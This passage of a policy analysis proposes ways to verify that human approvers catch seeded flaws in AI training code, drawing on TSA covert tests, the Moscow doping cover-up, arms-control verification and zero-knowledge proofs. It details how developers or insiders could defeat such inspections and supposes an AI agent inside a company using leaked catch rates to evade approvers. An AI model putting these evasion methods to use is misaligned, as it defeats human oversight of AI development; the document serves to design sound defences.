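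TSA replied that airport police had spread the information first and that the employee who sent the email thought the testers might be impostors. The inspector general did not believe the impostor explanation, because nobody at TSA had alerted the police or the FBI. He did not show that any airport did better because of the email, but he concluded that advance notice distorts results and makes them useless for comparing airports.

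Even a partial leak can turn a failing score into a passing one. Suppose approvers normally catch 30% of seeded flaws, but catch 90% when they know that a change is a test. If somebody warns them about 30 of the 50 flaws seeded in a quarter, they will catch about 27 of those and six of the other 20. Their score will be 33 out of 50, or 66%, which is enough to pass at a threshold of 50%.

Inspectors could check for a leak by planting some sound changes as well as flawed ones, then comparing how long approvers take over the sound ones and over ordinary changes of the same length. If the average was 40 minutes for planted sound changes and eight minutes for ordinary ones, approvers could probably tell which changes were tests, since the planted changes had no flaws to explain the extra time. But a developer that expected this check could tell approvers to keep every change open for 40 minutes.

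Keeping a test completely secret is also hard. The inspector general still tells each airport's TSA director before a test, to avoid conflicts with the airport's operations. Somebody at an AI developer would similarly have to know enough to stop a planted flaw from taking effect. To detect leaks, inspectors could give each of these people a different false date for the next test and watch whether approvers slow down on one of the dates. But a leaker who suspected a trick could wait for better information.

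### Picking the reviewer, spotting the style and stealing the key

A developer that knows which changes are tests can send them to its best approvers. To prevent this, software controlled by the inspectorate could assign changes at random. Inspectors could also check afterwards how the seeded flaws were distributed. If five approvers share the work equally, each should get about ten of 50 seeded flaws. The chance that a particular approver gets 20 or more is less than one in a thousand, so inspectors would have good reason to suspect interference if the strongest approver did. Neither measure would detect a strong approver sitting beside a weak one or using the weak one's account.

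The developer may also learn to recognise planted flaws. It receives the answer key after each test, so at 50 flaws a quarter it would have 200 labelled examples within a year, and it could train an AI model on them to pick out new ones. To check for this, inspectors could ask somebody who has never written flaws for that developer to write a fifth of each batch. Suppose approvers catch 36 of 40 flaws by the usual writers but only four of ten by the newcomer, although pilot reviewers found both sets equally hard. A gap that large would happen by chance about once in 500 times. But the pilot reviewers' difficulty grades are rough, so the developer could reasonably argue that the newcomer's flaws were harder.

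Dividing custody of the answer key makes it harder to steal, though perhaps not hard enough to stop a government's intelligence service. Inspectors could also set traps in the stored key by listing a few sound code changes as flawed and describing defects that aren't there. They would store the list of traps separately. An approver who rejected one of those changes and cited the imaginary defect would find it very hard to explain innocently. A careful thief would avoid the traps by first checking each entry against the code, which an AI model could do quickly.

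### The Moscow anti-doping laboratory

The Moscow laboratory covered up doping while it held WADA accreditation, and there is no sign that it had to cheat on WADA's planted samples to do so.

In July 2016 Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA had appointed to investigate, found beyond reasonable doubt that Russia's sports ministry had controlled the laboratory's results from at least late 2011 until August 2015. When a first test suggested that an athlete had doped, staff stopped work and sent the bottle number and a few details to a go-between, who got the athlete's name from Russia's anti-doping agency. The deputy sports minister then answered either "quarantine", which meant that the laboratory should finish the analysis by the rules, or "save", which meant that it should report a negative result and alter its computer records to match.

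McLaren counted 643 positive samples that went through this procedure, and called the figure a minimum because he did not have full access to Russian records. More than half of the orders for Russian athletes were "save", while 88% of those for foreign athletes were "quarantine".

Poor results on planted samples would at least have given some warning, but the laboratory seems to have passed the tests that WADA gave it at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA's *Report of the Independent Observers*, the best evidence on this, records that the laboratory's Sochi branch had "successfully participated" in several rounds of planted-sample tests, and in WADA's double-blind programme, up to the end of the Games. The report gives no scores, and its statement does not cover the main site in Moscow, which did have technical problems. A WADA commission reported in November 2015 that the laboratory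 had analysed about 3,000 samples in early 2013 with a method that fell short of a new standard. When the laboratory analysed them again properly, it found six positives that it had missed, though only two were above the required limit.

Rodchenkov, who directed both sites, swore in *Affidavit of Dr. Grigory M. Rodchenkov* (2017) that he and his colleagues had swapped Russian athletes' urine for clean urine at those Games, and that officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles. He also swore that in May 2008 the Moscow laboratory tested 18 race walkers, found the banned blood-boosting drug EPO in all of them, and reported all 18 as negative. Rodchenkov took part in the fraud and had an interest in blaming his superiors, but McLaren confirmed much of his account of the laboratory with emails and forensic tests.

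Under this system, the laboratory would probably have reported a planted sample correctly, because the ministry had no reason to save a sample that belonged to no real athlete. Planted samples can therefore show that chemists are able to find a drug, but not that they will report it when a medal is at stake.

An AI developer could do the same thing with seeded flaws. Approvers might review every change carefully and tell a manager about each flaw before they enter a decision. The manager would let them block the seeded flaws, but when a real flaw threatened an important release, he would tell them to approve the change and write nothing down. The catch rate would be high and accurate, and because the approvers had entered the approval themselves, the developer would have no override to report.

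One countermeasure is to plant some flaws in changes that managers badly want. WADA's equivalent would have been to send in a positive sample under the name of a Russian champion. But the people who would have to help may be part of the scheme, as Russia's anti-doping agency was.

Close observation did not solve the problem at Sochi. WADA's observers visited the laboratory at various times of day and night and had access to all its operations and documents. Guards watched its only entrance. Yet according to Rodchenkov, the FSB had a command centre next door, and one of its officers controlled access between the two buildings. The observers called the Games a milestone for Olympic anti-doping work. Resident inspectors at an AI developer might likewise watch approvers work without ever hearing a manager tell them what to decide.

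The ministry's control of the laboratory was public knowledge. Tetrault-Farber (2013) reported in *Russia's Main Anti-Doping Lab Under Fire Before Sochi* that the director's secretary had referred questions to the ministry, which controlled the laboratory. WADA already had an independence rule in force, and since 2021 it has also required laboratories to be organisationally independent of sports bodies (Saad, Salama and colleagues, 2021, *Olympic anti-doping laboratory*). Approvers who work for the developer can't be independent in that sense. An agreement could require at least one approver of the most consequential changes to work for someone else, although that person would know the code less well.

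### Changes that never reach a declared approver

The commission also learned of a second laboratory in Moscow, controlled by the city government. It concluded that this laboratory had helped the cover-up by destroying samples, and suspected that it screened samples so that only clean ones reached the accredited laboratory, but could not establish exactly what it did. Staff at the accredited laboratory also described unofficial samples that arrived each month without the usual bottles or paperwork. Rodchenkov had them tested and ordered staff to destroy the records.

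WADA's planted samples could reveal nothing about work done outside the official system. A developer could similarly keep a second copy of its training code and make important changes there. Perfect catch rates at the declared approval points would then mean very little.

Inspectors can look for such a route by starting from the systems in use instead of the approval log. They would pick files at random from the code training the next model and ask for the approval behind the latest change to each. As with plant shipments, a sample of 59 would probably be enough to reveal a problem that affected 5% of the files. But inspectors can sample only systems they know about.

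Computing records could help find the others. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Outsiders check the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The host then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

In a 90-day quarter, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 1.08 million could run 500 chips for the whole quarter, which could be plenty to modify an existing model. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

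### Evidence that should agree with the score

A random re-review of past approvals is probably the best check on whether a catch rate reflects ordinary work. Suppose approvers review 2,000 changes in a quarter and catch 20 serious real flaws and 80% of the seeded ones. If they catch real flaws at the same rate, there were about 25 and they missed about five. Outside reviewers who checked a random tenth of the approved changes should then find at most one missed flaw. If they found five, the approvers had probably missed about 50, and their catch rate for real flaws would be nearer 29% (20 of 70).

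The outside reviewers will miss flaws too, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one, but it is still useful. If approvers had missed 50 flaws and the outside reviewers caught only half of those they looked at, the reviewers would find at least one about 92% of the time.

WADA tried something similar in 2012. After a Russian coach reported that the Moscow laboratory was hiding positive results, WADA had 67 athletes' samples sent to its accredited laboratory in Lausanne. In one sample that Moscow had reported as negative, the Lausanne laboratory found signs of six steroids and commented that "no accredited laboratory should have missed" them. The urine also seemed to come from a different person than the urine Moscow had analysed. The Moscow laboratory said that a technician had dropped the original sample and replaced it to avoid punishment. There was too little urine left to confirm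 the finding.

A re-review also depends on records that the developer cannot alter. In December 2014 WADA told the Moscow laboratory to keep all its stored samples. Rodchenkov confirmed that they were safe, then had 1,417 thrown away three days before the auditors arrived. McLaren later put the number destroyed at about 8,000. The remaining samples included 37 positives that the laboratory had reported as negative, and someone opened bottles overnight so that staff could replace the urine. WADA collected the laboratory's computer files in January 2019, and The Insider, an investigative news site, reported that somebody had still been deleting evidence weeks earlier. Inspectors should therefore receive a copy of each change on the day it is approved, not when they ask for it. They would still not receive changes that the developer never declared.

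Insiders did more than test scores to expose the cheating in Moscow and San Francisco. A screener's letter led to the official investigation at the airport. In Russia, the runner Yuliya Stepanova secretly recorded her coach and a fellow athlete, and Rodchenkov's allegations led to McLaren's investigation. An agreement should let approvers report directly to the inspectorate and protect them when they do. This protection may not be enough. The San Francisco screener sued for wrongful dismissal three months after the letter, and Rodchenkov fled Russia because he feared for his safety.

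Interviews work badly while the person still depends on the people under suspicion. In January 2014 Rodchenkov told WADA's science director that he was forced to do things in his job, but would not say what. When the commission interviewed him in 2015, he refused to be recorded and gave guarded answers. He gave a full account only after he had left the country. Inspectors should also interview former approvers, preferably abroad, although some will have grudges and not all governments will let former approvers travel.

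The inspectorate should not average all this evidence into one score. If approvers caught 48 of 50 seeded flaws but two approvers said privately that managers had warned them about the test, the inspectorate should withhold a pass until it has investigated. Finding no contradictory evidence is more reassuring if inspectors looked hard for it and the approvers were free to talk.

### The inspectors' own reasons to pass or fail a state

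An inspectorate may also want a particular result. If it fails a powerful country's main developer, that country might leave the agreement, so its senior officials could prefer to seed easy flaws or count doubtful catches. Inspectors from a rival country might want the developer to fail. An inspectorate that never finds anything may also struggle to defend its budget.

WADA had a strong reason to be lenient before Sochi. *Anti-Doping Lab to Be Reformed, Mutko Says* (Pfeifer, 2013) reported that, less than three months before the Games, WADA had provisionally suspended the Moscow laboratory for six months and would keep it out of Sochi unless it followed a disciplinary committee's recommendations. *Russia promises reform at Moscow lab* (SBS) reported that the laboratory had until 1 December to bring in outside experts, but until 1 April 2014, more than five weeks after the Games ended, to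 carry out the full programme of improvements. WADA's own commission later found "a distinct desire not to revoke the accreditation" before the Olympics. WADA suspended the laboratory in November 2015, after the commission reported, and announced the following April that it had revoked the accreditation (WADA, 2016).

Cross-checks between inspectors would make such favours harder. Two teams could test the same approval point without sharing their plans, much as international auditors could check a national authority's catch rate with their own seeded flaws. A large gap between the teams' results would be grounds for an investigation. Each team could also re-mark a sample of the other's results before seeing the original marks.

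A disagreement between inspectors would not prove bias. TSA's internal affairs office identified five incidents that looked like security breaches and that San Francisco's airport had not reported to headquarters. The inspector general reviewed the same five and decided that only one should have been reported, partly because TSA's definitions were open to interpretation. A precise answer key would make such honest disagreements less likely.

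The teams also need to be independent of each other and of the developer. The Lausanne laboratory was a useful check on the Moscow laboratory, but had helped train it. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* cites a newspaper report that the head of the Lausanne laboratory was at the Sochi laboratory during the Games, supposedly as a representative of the Russian sports ministry, and that his own laboratory was paid for the work. This doesn't show that he did anything improper, but an AI inspectorate should not ask people with such ties to check a developer's score. Excluding them would shrink an already small pool of experts.

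Even an accurate result can be ignored. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in 2026 that officials had not responded to an inspector general's classified report on serious weaknesses in US airport screening five months after receiving it. An agreement could guard against this by setting a deadline for acting on each verdict. But if a fail automatically stopped a country's AI development, inspectors would be under heavy pressure not to record one. That pressure would be lower if a fail first led to the milder steps suggested for inconclusive results.

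## Reporting results without revealing designs

Governments that join the agreement will want to know whether each other's developers passed, and why they should believe the result. The best evidence would be the planted flaws, the approvers' answers and the surrounding code. But this material could also help a competitor build better models or a saboteur get past the approvers.

No inspectorate has had to write such a report, so the format proposed here is an inference. The technical aids come from arms control and cryptography.

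### What could leak, and to whom

A seeded flaw is convincing only if the code around it is realistic, so showing someone the flaw can reveal the developer's design. If inspectors alter the script that sets how much of each kind of data a model trains on, anyone who reads the flaw also sees the proportions, and a rival could copy them. Even a one-line description can reveal a training method. A competitor who learned that an approver had missed "an error in how the model grades its own practice problems" would learn that the developer trains models by having them grade their own practice problems.

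Catch rates by type of flaw are more useful to a saboteur than an overall rate. If approvers catch every altered safety test but only 78% of disabled safeguards, a saboteur would know to disable a safeguard. So would an AI agent inside the company, if it were trying to evade the approvers and could read the report. The inspectorate would therefore have to keep these rates off any system that the company's agents can search.

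Readers can also work out a hidden score by subtraction. Suppose the inspectorate announces that approvers caught 59 of 61 flaws, and an official later mentions that they caught all 52 flaws unrelated to safeguards. Anyone can then calculate that they caught seven of the nine safeguard-related flaws.

Published flaws could also end up in the training data of later models. An AI reviewer might then recognise those flaws from memory, and inspectors who reused them would overestimate how well it finds new ones. A model that writes code changes might learn which tricks had fooled people. Some AI benchmarks include a unique string of characters in each file so that developers can filter the files out of their training data. This works only if developers do the filtering, and it fails when somebody copies the text without the string.

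The inspectorate would be a target for attackers because it would hold secrets from several developers. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses.

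METR's staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality. Details of unreleased models go only to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames (METR, 2026). An inspectorate would need similar rules for its answer keys. It would be safer still if most of the detail never left the developer's premises.

### A report in three layers

The full record could stay on those premises, where resident inspectors and approved visitors could read it. The inspectorate's headquarters would receive scores by category, and member states would receive a result of pass, fail or inconclusive.

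Suppose inspectors plant 61 flaws at an approval point over about four months, under the plan that lets approvers miss two and still demonstrate a 90% catch rate. The approvers catch 59. They also wrongly reject four of 60 sound changes, which is few enough to meet the 20% limit on false alarms. Headquarters would see these scores:

| Kind of flaw | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading safety tests | 20 | 20 |
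| Contaminated training data | 12 | 12 |
| Disabled safeguards | 9 | 7 |
| Undisclosed gains in capability | 5 | 5 |
| False summaries of results | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 61 | 59 |

Both misses involved disabled safeguards. This could be chance. If all 61 flaws were equally easy to miss, both misses would fall in the same category about 22% of the time. But seven catches out of nine only support a claim that the catch rate for disabled safeguards is at least about 45%, so inspectors would have good reason to plant more flaws of this kind in the next round.

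The entry for this test would look different to each reader.

| Reader | Sample entry | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on the premises | "Item 37: monitor stops checking one group of agents. Approved after six minutes as routine tidying. Missed." The code, answer key and screen record are attached. | Why the approver missed the flaw, and whether it was a fair test |
| Inspectorate headquarters | The scores above, the difficulty of the flaws, the four false alarms and the planting frequency | Where review is weak, but little about how the developer trains its models |
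| Member states | "January to April. Required catch rate: 90%, at 95% confidence. Result: pass." | That the developer met the standard, if they trust the inspectorate |

Member states would not learn that the approvers had passed with nothing to spare. One more miss would have made the result inconclusive.

A separate verdict for every approval point would reveal which ones were weak. Giving states one verdict per developer, based on its weakest approval point, would be safer. A saboteur who read that a developer had failed would then know that it had at least one weak approval point, but not which one.

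METR has already used a simpler version of this layering. For its first report on whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, it wrote a private report for each of four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report, but had no editorial control over the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. An inspectorate should include a similar statement with each verdict, because redacting a file name matters much less than redacting the reason for a pass.

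### Managed access

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any site in another member state. The host must let inspectors in, but it may use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

The treaty's Verification Annex lists several ways to do this. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether particular banned or controlled chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nobody is breaking the treaty there.

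At an AI developer, managed access might work like this:

1. Before the test, the inspectorate and the developer agree what the developer may mask, such as model names, data proportions and the settings of a training run.
2. After the test, visiting inspectors read the records on the developer's computers, in a room where they cannot copy anything.
3. They choose some records at random and check the original marks against the answer key.
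4. If the developer masks something they need, it has to offer another form of evidence. For example, it could run the sound and altered versions of a scoring script on invented data while the inspectors watch.

Re-marking a random sample of catches can be quite effective at exposing false marks. Suppose the original inspectors wanted to spare a powerful developer and recorded six misses as catches, raising the score from 53 to 59. If a visiting team re-marked ten of the 59 recorded catches, it would have about a 69% chance of finding at least one false mark. Re-marking 30 would raise that chance to about 99%.

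Managed access is the most mature of the three aids because it needs no new technology and OPCW inspectors have long inspected ordinary chemical plants while protecting commercial secrets. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so governments have tried the hardest form of managed access only in exercises. Code is also harder to mask than a laboratory. Inspectors can learn that a banned chemical is absent without learning what else is in the sample, but they often can't judge whether a flaw was fair without reading the code around it.

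AI companies have started to accept something similar. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It had therefore begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and would rely on outside evaluators to share evidence and conclusions.

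### Hardware that releases only the score

Nuclear inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a warhead without learning how the warhead works. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed measuring equipment with an "information barrier" between the detectors and the inspectors. The detectors measured radiation from the container, and a computer checked whether the contents were weapons-grade plutonium and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The inspectors saw only a green or red light.

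The host had reason to fear that such a box secretly recorded the design, and the inspectors had reason to fear that the host had rigged it to show green for anything. The project ended without the IAEA using the equipment for real inspections.

A computer that released only the result of a seeded-flaw test would have the same problem. Both sides would first examine its program. The program would take in the answer key and the marked decisions in encrypted form, count the catches and false alarms, and compare these counts with the limits. It would then release a signed verdict and erase everything else.

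Some commercial chips offer a version of this called confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted in memory while it runs a program, and gives outsiders a signed statement of which program it is running. Baker and colleagues noted that some of these features are already common because they improve ordinary cybersecurity. But they warned that if rival states used the chips with each other, one side might not trust the suppliers. Engineers would need to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and existing AI chips might need replacing.

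The party with the most reason to cheat might also host the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems. A host with such keys could forge the statement about which program was running.

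Counting to 61 does not require an AI chip, so the inspectorate could use a much simpler computer that both sides can examine. It could order ten identical machines, choose nine at random to take apart, and use the tenth. A single rigged machine would then have only a one-in-ten chance of being used, and rigging more would make detection almost certain.

This would protect only the counting. A person still has to mark the answers, deciding for example whether an approver who wrote "these totals look odd" had really noticed that blank replies counted as refusals. The machine can keep the marks from reaching other governments, but it can't check whether they are right.

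### Proving a pass without revealing the results

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads that doesn't require trusting a computer with the measurements.

Inspectors would start with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and check whether another warhead matches it. They would fire neutrons through each warhead at a set of detectors on the far side. The pattern of neutrons that got through would normally reveal the design. To prevent this, the host would secretly load each detector with counts beforehand. If a genuine warhead lets 600 neutrons reach one detector, the host loads that detector with 400. If it lets 250 reach another, the host loads 750. Every detector then finishes at about 1,000, so the inspectors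 see a flat image with no information about the design.

If the host substitutes a fake that lets 700 neutrons reach the first detector, the total is 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is usually around 32, so an excess of 100 is fairly strong evidence of a mismatch, and there would be other detectors to compare.

The host could try to load the detectors to suit the fake. The inspectors therefore ask for two sets of detectors with identical loads, and toss a coin to decide which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the warhead under test. If the host has adjusted one set for the fake, half the time that set will go behind the template, where it will give the wrong total. After five rounds, each with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1/32, or about 3%.

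A team including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method in 2016 with metal cubes instead of warheads. The detectors were tubes of gel in which neutrons leave bubbles, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. No arms-control treaty has adopted the method.

For catch rates, random numbers would serve as the hidden loads. The inspectorate already publishes a fingerprint of the answer key before each test. It could also publish a separate commitment to each result, using a method the cryptographer Torben Pedersen described in 1991. Outsiders could then add up the results without seeing them, which ordinary fingerprints don't allow.

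In the earlier example of ten changes, four had flaws, and the approver missed the flaw in number 7. For each flaw, let *b* be 1 if she caught it and 0 if she missed it, and let *r* be a secret random number. The inspectorate publishes the remainder after dividing 2^*b* × 3^*r* by 23.

| Flawed change | *b* (secret) | *r* (secret) | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
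| 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

A member state multiplies the published numbers and gets 3 × 18 × 2 × 9 = 972, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so this product is a commitment to the total. The inspectorate then reveals that the values of *b* add up to 3 and those of *r* to 20. The state checks that 2³ × 3²⁰ also leaves a remainder of 6. It now knows that the approver caught three of the four flaws, but not which one she missed.

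An inspector could cheat by entering a *b* of 2 for one flaw, so she also has to prove that each *b* is either 0 or 1. The scheme is easy to break with numbers this small, so a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long.

With 61 flaws, the inspectorate could hide even the total and prove only that it is 59, 60 or 61. Suppose it is 59:

1. The inspectorate sends the state an opening number for each of the three possible totals.
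2. The state replies with one random number.
3. The inspectorate splits that number into three parts, one for each possible total, and gives an answer for each part.

The inspectorate can fake the answers for 60 and 61 by choosing their parts in advance. The state's random number then determines the part for 59, and the inspectorate can answer that one only if 59 is the true total. The state sees three correct answers and can't tell which two are fake. If the approvers had caught 58, the inspectorate would need to fake all three answers and would almost certainly fail.

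The technology behind these proofs is mature. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used more complicated ones since 2016 to hide the amounts people pay. An ordinary laptop could handle the proof for a sum of 61 results.

Proofs about what an AI model did are much newer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. An inspectorate could use one to show that the agreed AI model had marked the approvers' explanations, and that nobody had swapped in a more generous model.

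The extra computation would be manageable for this purpose. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reported that the system processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip, which takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally. If marking each of the 61 answers took 1,024 tokens, all the proofs would take less than ten minutes, after a one-off setup of about 39 minutes. But the developers do not guarantee that their paper, formally verified design and running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Whoever checks a proof normally also sees the question and the reply, so hiding those from member states would take further work.

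These proofs cannot show that the planted flaws were realistic or that the records were true. If an inspector planted 61 obvious spelling mistakes and the approvers caught 59, the proof would be just as valid. If somebody marked a miss as a catch before making the commitments, the false total would still pass verification.

Warhead inspectors have a similar problem when they compare a warhead with a template. They can prove that the two match, but if the template is fake, a match shows only that the host owns two identical fakes. One solution is to choose the template at random from missiles on active duty, where a country is unlikely to keep fakes. For seeded flaws, reusing real bugs from the developer's records would serve the same purpose.

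### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models illustrates how secrecy affects a report. METR controlled the methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

The company redacted heavily. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR listed the important evidence it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of what might slow the work down. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

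The problem was much smaller eight months earlier, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models. The version METR read included only five passages that were missing from the public one.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported McCandlish's defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is reasonable, because an agreement meant to control AI self-improvement would be counterproductive if its inspectors taught every developer how to speed up. But a company that wants to hide something embarrassing could make the same argument, and readers can't tell which motive is behind a redaction.

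Readers could still check some of the reasoning. METR published its analysis of Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. It estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure for models from all developers was 1.4. A sceptic could use these numbers to argue that the acceleration was modest. Readers could also learn that METR took no money for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, that there were about 15 interviews, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

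Readers could not check how METR had weighed the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that this evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence did. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up was subjective, and readers could not see everything it was based on.

A pass-or-fail report can hide how close a result was to the threshold, as Anthropic's public wording did in August. The company said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.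 The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell how close the number was to 2. Member states that saw only "pass" would likewise not know that the result was 59 catches out of 61.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

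METR's work had limits besides redaction. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also admitted that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would be better placed to deal with both problems.

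### How much other states should see

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, so it is too early to talk of auditing compliance. This objection applies to catch rates too, because inspectors would still be learning how to write realistic flaws. A government can accept a bare "pass" from a laboratory test when chemists have refined that test for decades.

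METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in May that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. However, it judged the evidence in Anthropic's own report inadequate and agreed only because of other evidence. It also found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". A government that received only METR's conclusion would not have learned of these criticisms.

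But most of the information a government needs to judge a catch rate contains no trade secrets. The inspectorate could tell all member states how many flaws it planted, how many the approvers caught, how often they raised false alarms, how common the flaws were in the queue, and how well pilot reviewers did on the same flaws. It could also list every redaction and say whether the verdict depended on it. In the example, this would show states that the approvers caught 59 of 61 flaws, just enough to pass, while giving competitors almost no information about how to train a model.

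A saboteur would learn slightly more from the total than from the verdict alone, since a low total would be encouraging. But a failing verdict would reveal nearly as much, and the OPCW already publishes laboratories' grades by name. The layered report should therefore probably publish the total with the verdict and keep only the category scores and the flaws confidential. Zero-knowledge proofs would still be useful for showing that the total matched the committed results without revealing those results.

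The realism of the flaws is harder to judge from outside. Governments could nominate experts to read a random sample of them on the developer's premises, under managed access. An American expert might read ten items at a Chinese developer, and a Chinese expert ten at an American one, under the same masking rules. Each would probably learn something of commercial value. If that were unacceptable, the two governments could ask experts from a third country to read the samples instead, though few countries have people who know enough about frontier training code and have no stake in the result.

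Legislators and regulators could form another layer. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. According to an AI-written summary by PulseAugur, METR has proposed sharing sensitive findings with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, but has warned that disclosure might discourage developers from looking for risks. Under an agreement, developers could not avoid the compulsory tests, but they might stop running voluntary ones if inspectors could publish those results too.

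Unlike Anthropic, the developer should not have the final say on redactions. The panel that settles disputes about flaws could decide instead. It would ask whether a detail would help someone build or sabotage a model, and would reject a redaction that served only to prevent embarrassment. If the panel upheld so many redactions that outside experts could not tell whether the flaws were fair, the inspectorate should report the result as inconclusive, even if reviewers caught 59 of the 61 flaws.
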